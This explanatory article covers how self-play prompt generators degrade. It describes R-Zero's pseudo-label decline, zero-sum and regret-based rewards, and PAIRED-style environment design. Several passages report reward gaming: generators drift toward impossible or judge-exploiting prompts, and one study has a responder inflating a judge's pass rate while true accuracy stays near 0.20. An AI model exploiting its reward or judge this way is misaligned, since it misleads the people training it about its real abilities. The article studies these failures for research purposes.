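# Degenerate prompt drift in co-evolving prompt generators

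## What is a co-evolving prompt generator, and how can it go wrong?

A co-evolving prompt generator is a language model that writes training prompts for another language model while both keep learning. The second model, called the responder, answers the prompts and is the one its developers want to improve. The generator is meant to keep its prompts suited to the responder's level as that level rises. Degenerate prompt drift occurs when the prompts shift during training towards ones that still earn the generator reward but no longer help the responder.

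The two roles can be two separate models or one model working under two different instructions. Papers also call the generator a creator, challenger, proposer, questioner or conjecturer, and the responder a solver or reasoner. (Confusingly, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, give the name "Generator" to the model that answers.)

### Training on a fixed set of prompts

A model that has only been pre-trained can continue a text, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Post-training changes this, and one common method uses human preferences. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's own attempts. They fitted a reward model to rankings on about 33,000 prompts, then used it to score the language model's answers to 31,000 prompts that customers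 had submitted. The model's answers changed throughout training, but the prompts stayed the same.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Its training data contain no correct scores, only people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Training adjusts the scores until their differences predict those choices. In the usual form, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B on prompt x is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1.

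Only the difference between scores matters here, so adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The human comparisons therefore don't establish whether a low score on one prompt means a worse answer than a high score on another. This is harmless as long as training only compares answers to the same prompt, but a generator's reward often depends on comparing scores across prompts. In the open-ended loop of *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), for instance, the reward for a prompt rises as the average score of its answers falls.

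*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to move beyond a fixed set of prompts: a prompt's usefulness depends on what the model can already do, and learning stops once the model has got all it can from the set. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) says that human-made tasks are expensive, hard to scale and eventually limit what the model can become. A generator that writes new prompts at the right level for the model would address all of these problems.

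### Once around the loop

Details differ between systems, but a generic round goes like this.

1. The generator receives an instruction such as "write a challenging mathematics problem" and produces a batch of prompts. Suppose one of them is "How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5?"
2. The responder samples several answers to each prompt, say eight.
3. A checker or judge scores the answers. If two of the eight give 400, the correct count, the solve rate p is 0.25.
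4. A formula turns those scores into a reward for the generator, perhaps highest when p is near one half, and the training algorithm updates the generator.
5. The updated generator writes a larger pool of prompts. A filter decides which of them enter the training set, and the responder trains on what remains.

The next round then begins with slightly changed versions of both models. Some systems freeze one role while they train the other, and some update both in the same step. In the fully automatic versions, no person reads the prompts during the process, so only the formula in step 4 and the filter in step 5 determine what counts as a good prompt.

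### The two kinds of update

Most of these loops change their models by group-relative reinforcement learning, usually in the form called GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation:

A = (r − mean) / std

The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. With two correct answers out of eight, scored 1 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the responder learns nothing from the scores, which is the basic reason difficulty matters so much in this field.

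The generator can learn by the same rule, with prompts in place of answers. Chu and colleagues treat a whole batch of prompts as one group, so a prompt becomes more likely when its reward is high relative to the rest of the batch. Even if every prompt in the batch is poor, the one with the highest reward still becomes more likely.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, learns from pairs of answers instead. Ye and colleagues, for example, sample several answers to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The update makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, and has the most effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO measures these changes against a frozen earlier copy of the model, called the reference. Rafailov and colleagues argue for keeping a model close to its reference because the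 reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and because a model that strays too far tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. GRPO usually includes a similar restraint called the KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the reference's.

A pair records only which answer scored higher. An unanswerable prompt also has a highest-scoring and a lowest-scoring answer, so unless it is screened out, it produces a training pair that looks like any other. *G-Zero* combines both kinds of update in one loop, using GRPO to train the model that writes prompts and DPO to train the model that answers them.

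### Where the scores come from

Exact checking is the most dependable source. A program runs the responder's code against tests or compares the responder's final answer with a known one. The check can still be wrong if the tests are weak or the reference answer is mistaken, but fluent prose doesn't affect its result.

Questions made up by a model often have no known answer, so many mathematics loops use majority voting, the method of *TTRL* (2025). The loop samples many answers from the responder, treats the most common one as correct (the "pseudo-label"), and scores each answer 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. The "solve rate" in such a loop is therefore the share of answers that match the most common one, whether or not it is correct.

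Taking more samples makes the majority vote more reliable only up to a point. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the vote's error into sampling error, which shrinks quickly as samples accumulate, and error that arises because the responder's most likely answer is wrong, which doesn't shrink. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the responder is right 40% of the time. By their bound, a vote among 101 samples picks the wrong answer at least 86% of the time, and a vote among 301 does so more than 99% of the time. Voting also produces a label for a question with no right answer, since one response can still be the most common.

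Open-ended requests (advice, stories, explanations) have no single right answer to check or vote on, so a reward model or another language model acts as judge. Loops with such a judge are the closest to ordinary assistant training, but researchers have studied them least. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a literature survey, found self-play work concentrated in domains with checkable answers.

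### Generators that learn and generators that rewrite

Some prompt generators are not trained. In eva, a system by Ye and colleagues, an algorithm picks the prompts whose best and worst answers differ most in score, and a language model writes variations on them. The reward determines which prompts get variations but does not update that model's weights. Ye and colleagues chose this design because they thought training the prompt writer directly "could lead to training instability".

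A generator trained by gradient, meaning one whose weights change to make high-reward prompts more likely, can drift much further than one that relies on selection and rewriting. Suppose one prompt in a batch is impossible and earns a high reward because the responder fails on it. The update makes similar prompts more likely, so the next batch contains more of them, and each one that earns an above-average reward makes such prompts more likely still. None of them needs to descend from a human-written prompt. Selection and rewriting can also move prompts a long way over many rounds, but every new prompt starts as an edit of an existing one, and the rewriter's tendencies stay the same throughout.

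So results from one kind of generator may not hold for the other. For example, a stable run with a rewriter is weak evidence that a trained generator would be stable under the same reward.

### Six ways for a prompt to go bad

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, attribute the decline of self-play loops to two broad processes. In concept drift, a model reinforces its own errors and moves away from what is true or meaningful. In diversity collapse, the tasks it generates cluster in familiar areas. A finer division is more useful for examining actual prompts. The example prompts below are invented.

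- An unanswerable prompt reads like an ordinary one but has no answer that could count as right. "A train leaves Lyon at noon at 90 km/h. When does it meet the train from Dijon?" The second train's speed and departure time are missing. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, name ambiguous definitions, missing conditions and contradictory assumptions as typical flaws in generated mathematics, and in their audit of R-Zero the share of valid questions (well posed, with an answer that someone could judge) fell from 76.5% to 39.5% over five rounds.
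- A senseless prompt contains no recognisable task. "Divide the loyalty of Tuesday by its second vowel and round down." Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, saw some of their open-ended runs end in what they call "adversarial nonsense".
- Repetitive prompts are fine one at a time. "Find the sum of the first 40 odd numbers" is a reasonable exercise. So is "A theatre has 1 seat in the first row, 3 in the second, 5 in the third and so on; how many seats are in 40 rows?" They are the same exercise, and a measure of shared wording will probably miss it.
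- A trivially easy prompt asks for something the responder has already mastered. "What is 6 + 7?" A reward for difficulty discourages these, but a generator that also earns a bonus for clear questions with good answers may collect the bonus this way.
- An off-distribution prompt is valid and may even be hard, but nobody would ask it. "Write the alphabet backwards, leave out every letter whose position is a prime number, and put the rest into Morse code." Besides wasting training on a useless skill, such prompts can take the reward model outside the range of its own training data, a risk that Ye and colleagues acknowledge for their system.
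- A judge-exploiting prompt earns reward through a mistake in the scoring. "Answer in one word: is the Earth larger than the Moon?" Suppose that the judge gives longer answers higher scores. The correct answer, "Yes", then scores badly, the prompt looks difficult, and a generator that earns reward for difficulty profits.

Judges often favor longer answers, as in that last example. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested judges on 50 comparisons designed to expose this bias, and GPT-4o-Mini chose the better answer in only 24% of them, or 66% with a written scoring guide. The responder, too, can exploit a judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), self-play on school mathematics raised the judge's pass rate from 0.716 to 0.938 while true accuracy stayed near 0.20.

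These failures overlap, and a generator can easily repeat one unanswerable question in fifty wordings. It still helps to distinguish them, because detecting each one takes different information, so no single filter can catch them all. A careful reader can spot a missing condition from the prompt alone, but has to look across a batch to spot repetition. Whether a prompt is too easy depends on the model answering it. "What is 6 + 7?" is a bad prompt for a strong model but may be a good one for a very weak model. Recognizing an off-distribution prompt requires knowing what people really ask, and a judge's mistakes can only be found by comparing its judgements with better ones.

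### Change that the loop is meant to produce

A curriculum is supposed to move away from its starting prompts, so a large distance from them doesn't by itself show that the drift is degenerate. The generator in *INFUSER* (2026) is meant to offer easier questions at first and harder ones as the responder improves. Over three rounds of Ye and colleagues' system, the average complexity of the prompts, as another model rated it on a five-point scale, rose from 2.90 to 3.98, and the mix shifted towards mathematics and coding. The responder improved over the same period, so an alarm based only on distance from the starting prompts might well have stopped a successful run.

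A change in the prompts is wanted only if training the responder on the new prompts makes it better at things people want from it. The direct test is its performance on held-out prompts, which people wrote and nobody uses for training. That test works for a whole round but is far too slow for a single prompt, since each prompt would need its own training run.

*CompassPlay* (2026) offers an estimate that requires less computation. Its algorithm computes the direction in which training on a candidate task would move the responder's weights, does the same for a set of reference problems with known solutions, and rewards the generator according to how closely the two directions agree. Both directions depend on the responder's current weights, so a task that was useful early on can lose its value later without anyone editing a rule. The estimate is also limited by its reference set. If the set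 covers only school algebra, a good geometry problem may look worthless, and someone still has to choose which problems represent what people want.

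## How does a training loop collapse, round by round?

R-Zero improves on held-out human prompts for two or three rounds and then gets worse. It is the best case to follow in detail because several groups have rerun it. Huang and colleagues designed it to need no human-written questions or answers, and they ran it on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Apart from one variant with a broader range of questions, the evidence in this section comes from small models generating mathematics.

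### One round of R-Zero

The generator and the responder start as copies of the same base model. In each round, the generator trains for 5 steps with the responder frozen, then the responder trains for 15 steps with the generator frozen.

The generator receives the same instruction every time. It must act as an expert setter of competition problems and write a new problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. It must also supply a final answer, but the algorithm takes its labels from the responder's votes instead.

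1. A program checks that the question sits between the required tags. If it doesn't, the reward is 0 and the remaining checks don't run.
2. The responder answers the question ten times, and p is the share of those answers that match the pseudo-label.
3. The question earns an uncertainty reward of 1 − 2|p − 1/2|. This is 1 when five answers match, 0.6 when three or seven match, and 0 when all ten do.
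4. A program compares the wording of all the questions in the batch using BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts shared words and short phrases. It groups questions that are close in wording, and each question loses |C|/B, where |C| is the size of its group and B the size of the batch.
5. The final reward is the uncertainty reward minus this penalty, with a floor of zero. A question with p = 0.5 whose group makes up a tenth of the batch therefore earns 0.9. GRPO updates the generator with these rewards.
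6. The updated generator writes a pool of 8,000 questions. The responder answers each one ten times, and the question enters the training set only if 3 to 7 of the answers agree.
7. The responder trains on the questions that remain. It samples five new answers to each, and the algorithm scores them against the pseudo-label.

None of these steps checks an answer against the truth. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, but five of the responder's ten answers are 12. The generator earns the full uncertainty reward, the question passes the filter, and the responder trains towards 12. In the next round, eight of its ten answers to a similar question might be 12. The filter would then discard that question as too easy, leaving the mistake uncorrected.

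Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half with a lower bound on the distance between the responder's current policy and the optimal one. The distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is largest at p = 0.5, where the constant β sets the strength of a regularizing term. But the optimal policy here is the one that earns the most reward for matching the vote, so the bound shows that the responder has room to change, not that the change would make its answers more correct.

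They also expected the filter to remove bad questions, since very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or ill-posed. But in *Questioning the Questions*, Li and colleagues found a larger share of invalid questions after the filter than before.

### Three rounds of gains

The early results were good. Huang and colleagues measured the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks, from school word problems to the AIME competition. Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pre-trained, started at 42.58 and reached 48.06, 48.44 and 49.07 after rounds one, two and three. Of the 6.49-point gain, 5.48 points came in the first round. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 49.18 to 54.69. Two OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama, gained less, 2.68 points at 3 billion parameters and 2.11 at 8 billion.

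Training the question generator raised the 4B model's first-round score by 3.70 points, from the 44.36 it reached with an untrained generator. Training added less for the 8B model, which scored 51.87 with an untrained generator and 53.39 with a trained one. Well over half of the 8B model's first-round gain did not depend on co-evolution.

Another ablation removed the restriction to mathematics from the generator's instruction, so the generator also wrote commonsense and logic questions. The average score on the seven mathematics benchmarks fell for the 4B model and rose for the 8B model, in both cases by about half a point or less.

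R-Zero's questions also compared well with human ones. In a comparison on the 4B model, training on human-labelled mathematics questions gave an average of about 50.5, R-Zero gave 49.9, and a mixture of the two gave 51.0. (R-Zero's average is higher here than in the main results because Huang and colleagues list different AIME scores for it.) Running R-Zero before training on the labelled questions gave a result 2.35 points higher than training on the labelled questions alone.

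### The labels get worse

While the benchmark scores rose, the pseudo-labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By that standard, the pseudo-labels were 79% correct in round one, 69% in round two and 63% in round three.

The questions got harder each round, as the designers intended. The responder from the end of round one correctly answered 59.0% of the round-one questions, 53.0% of the round-two questions and 47.0% of the round-three questions. Harder questions make the vote less reliable, so the labels get worse as the generator improves.

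The same data hint at how much the responder was really learning. Between the start of training and the end of round three, its accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.0% on the round-one questions, from 52.5% to 53.5% on the round-two questions, and from 44.0% to 50.5% on the round-three questions. Each figure is based on 200 questions and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the one-point rise could easily be chance.

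A separate audit, using Gemini as the annotator and samples of 500 questions, found label accuracy for the 4B model of 71.0%, 56.2%, 48.8% and 42.2% over four rounds. The table shows both audits alongside the benchmark scores, and includes a variant in which one set of weights plays both roles.

| Round | Score, separate models | Label accuracy, GPT-4o audit | Label accuracy, Gemini audit | Score, shared weights | Label accuracy, shared weights |
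|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | – | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

The audits differ by 14 points in round three, more than three times what random sampling would usually produce. The annotators, the choice of questions, or both must have contributed to the gap, so it would be a mistake to join the two series or to quote the 63% and the 42.2% as if they came from one measurement. Accuracy fell in every round in both audits.

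Neither series separates wrong votes on good questions from votes on unanswerable ones. An annotator model may well answer an unanswerable question too, and if its answer matched the vote, the vote would count as a correct label.

### Smaller models and shared weights fail sooner

The 4B model improved for three rounds, then lost 2.55 points in the fourth. The 0.6B model peaked after round one and then declined. Huang and colleagues found that greater model size delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

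Sharing weights between the roles also made the decline start earlier. The 4B model with shared weights peaked in round one and declined in each of the next three rounds, ending at 43.89. Its labels were less accurate from the start. Huang and colleagues suspect overconfidence, because the model that sets the problem also answers it and has the same biases in both roles. Alternatively, because the weights are shared, every update that teaches the model to write uncertain questions also changes how it answers them, which could hurt its performance even if the labels were perfect. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

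### Do wrong labels explain the fall?

Huang and colleagues argue that learning from more and more wrong answers can't fully explain the responder's decline, and probably isn't even the main cause. If bad labels were responsible, one might expect every model to start declining at about the same label accuracy. Yet the 0.6B model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model kept improving until its label accuracy fell to 48.8%. The researchers suggest that a more basic cause may be a form of model collapse, in which a model trained on its own output loses variety and amplifies its biases.

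The comparison is weaker than it looks, because both percentages come from the round in which the model peaked, and the harm came in the next round. If the accuracy listed for a round describes the labels that the responder trained on in that round, which is the natural reading of the algorithm, then the 0.6B model got worse on labels that were 53.4% correct, while the 4B model still improved on labels that were 48.8% correct. The gap between the two models would then be less than 5 points, compared with more than 20 in the first comparison, and sampling error alone could account for it.

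The 4B results fit a simple threshold in label accuracy. The table covers eight rounds of training, counting both the separate and the shared versions. The score rose in the four rounds where at least 48.8% of the labels were correct and fell in the four where at most 46.6% were.

This doesn't prove that wrong labels are responsible. Eight rounds from two runs are very little evidence, and over the same rounds more of R-Zero's questions also became invalid or repeated the same exercises. A threshold in label accuracy could mark the point where all of these problems together outweighed the benefit of more practice.

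Finding no common threshold wouldn't rule out label noise as the primary cause either. A small model might tolerate fewer wrong answers than a large one. The kind of error may also matter, since mistakes that all push towards the same false rule should do more harm than scattered ones. Settling the question would require training two copies of a responder on the same late-round questions, one with the original labels and one with corrected labels. Until then, the safe conclusion is only that the percentage of correct labels doesn't by itself predict when a given model will start to decline.

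### What happens after round four

Huang and colleagues' figures stop one round after the 4B model's peak, but *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five rounds of R-Zero. The 4B model fell from 49.1 after round three to 42.9 after round five, almost exactly where it had started. The 8B model also peaked early and then declined, but it still scored 53.1 after round five, about 4 points above its base.

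*Questioning the Questions* reports the longest run, which used R-Zero's released code to train the 4B model for ten rounds. (Chengsong Huang, first author of the R-Zero paper, also co-authored this one.) The score peaked at 49.10 in round three and fell to 34.60 by round ten. That is 11.57 points below the base model, so the responder had lost abilities it had before training. A ten-round version that also checked questions for validity and novelty finished 5.75 points above the base.

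Li and colleagues found that by round ten, the responder's majority answer was correct for only 2.06% of the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol judged valid. Their scoring counts a missing answer as wrong, so the figure may include some questions on which the vote produced no usable answer. Unlike the two earlier audits, this one excludes unanswerable questions, yet the votes were still nearly useless as labels. The same responder was averaging 34.60 on the human-written benchmarks. The generator seems to have moved to well-posed questions that the responder almost never answered correctly.

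The reruns in *Questioning the Questions* differed from the original. The generator wrote 10,000 candidate questions per round instead of 8,000, and the filter admitted questions with up to 8 matching answers out of 10, whereas Huang and colleagues describe a limit of 7. The responder's answers agree more often on the questions added by the higher limit, so the labels for those questions are probably somewhat more accurate than average. The looser filter is therefore unlikely to have caused the collapse.

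### Base scores differ between papers

Reported gains, such as R-Zero's 6.49 points, depend on who measured the base model. Chu and colleagues also reran R-Zero to compare it with J-Zero, and in their runs it peaked in round two. All four papers below report averages for Qwen3-4B-Base over the same seven benchmarks.

| Source | Base score | R-Zero's peak | Gain | Last R-Zero score given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
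| Huang and colleagues | 42.58 | 49.07 (round 3) | 6.49 | 46.52 (round 4) |
| Li and colleagues, *R-Diverse* | 42.58 | 49.07 (round 3) | 6.49 | 42.9 (round 5) |
| Chu and colleagues | 44.31 | 48.36 (round 2) | 4.05 | 48.36 (round 2) |
| Li and colleagues, *Questioning the Questions* | 46.17 | 49.10 (round 3) | 2.93 | 34.60 (round 10) |

The peak scores in *R-Diverse* match those in the R-Zero paper to the second decimal place on every benchmark, so they were probably taken from that paper and aren't an independent replication. Only the scores for later rounds are new.

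In the other three papers, the peak scores are within one point of each other, but the base scores span 3.6 points. Differences in grading may partly explain this. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether an answer matched the reference, whereas *Questioning the Questions* used Qwen3-32B. Grading choices also affect a base model's score more than a trained model's, because a base model may solve a problem but not state the answer in the expected form. R-Zero's released code gives a tenth of the responder's reward for correct formatting. Some of the early "reasoning" gain could therefore come from the responder learning to format its answers correctly, and this effect would be larger in a paper that graded the base model strictly.

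The seven base scores in the original paper's main results table average 39.5, but the table lists the average as 42.58. An appendix lists higher base scores on two of the benchmarks (87.79 instead of 72.56 on GSM8K, and 41.04 instead of 34.8 on OlympiadBench), which bring the average to about 42.6. The listed average is therefore probably right and the two scores in the main table wrong, which would make the gain on GSM8K closer to 4 points than the apparent 20.

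Gains are only comparable within one paper, where the same people graded the model before and after training. The ten-round result is a collapse whichever base average is used, because 34.60 is well below the lowest one stated.

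## Why does a generator rewarded for difficulty write impossible prompts?

R-Zero rewards its generator for questions that split the responder's answers. An even simpler rule would reward the generator whenever the responder fails, since the responder has little left to learn from prompts it already handles well. This rule would reward the generator most reliably for prompts that nobody could answer, because the responder will fail on them no matter how much it is trained.

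Consider three invented prompts, with an exact checker that gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- A trivial prompt: "How many days are there in a week?" The responder always gets this right.
- A learnable prompt: "How many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 5?" The responder finds the answer, 15, a quarter of the time.
- An impossible prompt: "A bag holds 12 red marbles and some blue ones. How many are blue?" Nothing in the question fixes the number, so the checker rejects every answer.

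In the table, the reward for success is the responder's average score, and the reward for failure is the negative of that average. Regret is the best achievable score minus the responder's average.

| Prompt | Average score | Best achievable score | Reward for success | Reward for failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
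| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator rewarded for the responder's success earns the most from the days-of-the-week prompt, and one rewarded for the responder's failure earns the most from the marbles prompt. Of the three rewards, only regret is highest for the counting problem, because the responder could score higher on that prompt than it does, which isn't true of the other two.

The failure reward favours impossible prompts more strongly as training goes on. With the three prompts in one batch, subtracting the batch average from each reward gives advantages of −0.58 for the trivial prompt, +0.17 for the learnable one and +0.42 for the impossible one, so at first the generator still learns to write some learnable problems. If the responder trains on the batch and comes to solve the learnable counting problem 90% of the time, the advantages become −0.37, −0.27 and +0.63. Training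 lowers the reward for learnable prompts but can never lower it for impossible ones, so a generator can begin with good problems and drift towards impossible ones without any change in the reward rule.

### Language Self-Play

Kuba and colleagues used a reward of this kind for open-ended instruction following. In their system, Language Self-Play, a single 3-billion-parameter model (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct) plays both roles, and a reward model scores the answers. If V(q) is the average score of the answers to prompt q, the generator's reward for writing q is −V(q). The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever the responder gains, the generator loses:

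min over the generator, max over the responder, of E[R(q, a)]

The generator's instruction forbids requests for things a language model can't do, but the zero-sum reward has no penalty for breaking this rule. A prompt that breaks it gets the same reward as any other prompt with equally bad answers.

The paper gives one sample prompt from each of three points in training. The prompt at 500 iterations is an ordinary question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. The prompt at 1,000 is for "a functional submarine that can dive to a depth of 100 meters" using only a 12-litre scuba tank. It begins "Follow these steps" but lists no steps. The prompt at 1,500 is for a new programming language that combines Python and Haskell, "in under 1000 characters". The responder's replies describe both later tasks as challenging, "if not impossible".

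One would expect this drift from the reward, but three examples are too few to measure it. Kuba and colleagues also trained two versions, a purely zero-sum one called LSP-Zero and another that adds a reward for quality, and they don't specify which one wrote the examples.

Both versions apply a KL penalty to the generator, with the starting model as the reference. Kuba and colleagues rely on it to stop the generator from producing meaningless strings.

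The penalty works much better against senseless prompts than against unanswerable ones. If the responder stayed fixed, the best generator under such a penalty would write each prompt with a probability proportional to

π_ref(q) · exp(reward(q) / β)

where π_ref(q) is the starting model's probability of writing the prompt and β is the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.1. The marble question, with a reward of 0, then becomes about 12 times more common relative to the counting problem, with its reward of −0.25. A string of random symbols would also earn 0 and gain the same factor of 12. But if the starting model writes such strings a billion times less often than normal questions, they remain extremely rare. The marble question is fluent English, and a small model may well write questions like it without any encouragement. Raising β would hold back the marbles too, but it would equally hold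 back any useful change in the prompts.

Even with the penalty, some runs still degenerated into nonsense. The runs with published scores went better. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, GPT-4o rated LSP-Zero's answers above the starting model's on 40.1% of the prompts. The same starting model trained by reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts won 40.9% of the time. (These comparisons allow ties, so a model would beat an identical copy of itself only about a third of the time.) When Kuba and colleagues trained that second model further with LSP-Zero, its win rate went from 40.9% to 40.0%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither difference means much. A zero-sum reward can evidently help a fresh model for a while, but these results give no sign that it helps one already trained by reinforcement learning.

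### The argument for regret

Researchers who train agents in simulated environments ran into the same problem earlier. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studied generators that build environments instead of writing prompts. In one experiment, the generator places the walls, the goal and the starting point of a maze, and an agent learns to find its way to the goal. A generator rewarded for the agent's failure learned to make mazes with unreachable goals.

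In another experiment, the agent was a simulated hopping robot, and the generator applied extra forces to its joints. Dennis and colleagues limited those forces at first and raised the limit over 300 iterations until the generator was as strong as the robot. From then on, the generator rewarded for failure drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training.

PAIRED, an alternative to rewarding difficulty alone, adds a second agent. The agent to be trained is called the protagonist, the extra one is called the antagonist, and the generator's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. If a wall seals off the goal of a maze, both agents score zero, so the generator's reward is also zero. The generator earns a positive reward only for mazes that the antagonist handles better than the protagonist.

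PAIRED can also reward the generator most for the easiest maze that the protagonist fails. An agent that reaches the goal in M steps, out of a maximum of T, scores 1 − 0.9·M/T. With a maximum of 250 steps, an antagonist that needs 25 steps scores 0.91, and one that needs 200 scores 0.28. If the protagonist fails both mazes, the shorter one gives the generator more than three times the reward. Once the protagonist learns the short mazes, the generator has to move on to longer ones.

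Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes that none of the agents had seen. In a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents whose generator was rewarded when they failed and 0% for agents trained on random layouts. In another, called Maze, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 18% of trials and the other two groups never did.

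Impossible tasks can also lead an agent to learn a useless strategy if it is trained only to maximize its worst-case score. Dennis and colleagues give an example with one possible task and one impossible task. The first strategy scores 0 on both, while the second scores 100 on the possible task and −1 on the impossible one. The first strategy has the better worst-case score, 0 against −1, but it has more regret because it gives up 100 points on the possible task, while the second gives up only 1 point on the impossible one.

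### When regret excludes impossible tasks

The argument for regret depends on an assumption about the scores. Suppose successful attempts score between S_min and S_max, and failed ones between F_min and F_max. Dennis and colleagues require the spread of scores within each class to be smaller than the gap between the best failure and the worst success, S_min − F_max. Then the following holds.

- If the agent fails a solvable task, its regret is at least as large as the gap.
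- If a task is impossible, every attempt is a failure, so the regret is at most F_max − F_min, which is smaller than the gap.
- If the agent already solves a task, the regret is at most S_max − S_min, which is also smaller than the gap.

As long as the agent still fails some solvable task, that task has higher regret than any impossible one. An exact checker easily meets the condition because its gap is 1 and its spread within each class is 0.

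A reward model may not meet this condition. Suppose successful answers score between 0.7 and 1, while failed ones score from 0 to 0.6 depending on how fluent and polite they are. The gap between the worst success and the best failure is then only 0.1. A clumsy answer to the marble question might score 0 when a fluent, polite one could have scored 0.6, a regret of 0.6. A fluent but wrong answer to a solvable problem might score 0.6 when a correct one would have scored 0.7, a regret of only 0.1. A generator rewarded for regret would then earn more for the marble question. Training on such questions might still teach the responder, for example, to explain that information is missing, but not to solve harder problems.

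A generator also can't learn from regret if everything it writes is impossible. When Dennis and colleagues tried a different way of placing objects in the maze, the longest routes their agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps instead of about 15. They suspect that an untrained generator using this method rarely built a solvable maze, so the mazes had zero regret and the generator had nothing to learn from. A language model starts from a much better position because many of its first prompts are answerable.

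### Regret that training can't reduce

The theorem also requires a single strategy that succeeds on every solvable task. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) examined what goes wrong when no such strategy exists. In their example, some mazes are T-shaped, with the goal in either the left or the right arm, and the agent can't see which. The correct arm earns 1 and the wrong one −1. An agent that knew where the goal was would earn 1, but an agent that has to guess averages 0, so its regret is 1 however long it trains.

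The other mazes are ordinary ones, with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, so their regret is never more than 0.9. A generator that maximizes regret will therefore eventually produce only T-mazes, even if the agent is still bad at ordinary mazes and could easily improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. It happens even when the regret values are exact.

Prompts can have the same property. Suppose a generator writes many versions of "I tossed a coin this morning. Was it heads or tails?" and marks "heads" correct for half of them and "tails" for the rest. The responder can't do better than 50%, so each of these prompts keeps a regret of about 0.5. Once the responder solves every real problem more than half the time, the coin questions have the highest regret. Requests that depend on a user's unstated tastes could cause a milder version of the problem.

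Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy, ReMiDi, that works in stages. The agent first trains against a regret-maximizing generator until neither can improve. The algorithm then freezes the agent's behavior in the situations it met in that generator's mazes, removes those mazes from the generator's options, and starts a new regret game on the rest. They prove that a new stage can't raise the worst regret on the remaining mazes, and in their experiments agents kept learning after ordinary regret training had stalled.

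In theory, the stages continue until the generator has used every possible maze, which Beukman and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible in practice. This would not work for prompts either, since nobody can list them all. A language-model loop would need a warning sign that is easier to check, perhaps that the responder has trained on many similar prompts without improving on them.

### Estimating the best achievable score

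The best achievable score on a new prompt is unknown, although the discussion so far has treated it as known. With an exact checker, it is 1 if the prompt is solvable and 0 if it is impossible. Calculating the true regret therefore requires knowing whether the prompt is solvable, which is what the generator's developers wanted to use regret to determine. In practice, every method uses an estimate.

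PAIRED uses the antagonist's score in place of the best achievable one. This works only if the difference between the two agents' scores reflects the difficulty of the task. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found a case where it doesn't. Their generator designed tracks for simulated cars. Early on, it found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist couldn't, and the protagonist never caught up. The reward was meant to produce challenging tasks, but after about 2 million training steps the tracks became much simpler. The generator still earned its reward because the antagonist did well on them and the protagonist did not. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks. One remedy they tested was to train the protagonist to imitate the antagonist.

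Regret can also be estimated with less compute and no second agent, by taking several attempts at a task and subtracting the average score from the best one. Dennis and colleagues tried this with a population of agents. It worked less well than PAIRED, but on their hardest mazes it still did better than using random layouts or rewarding the generator when the agent failed.

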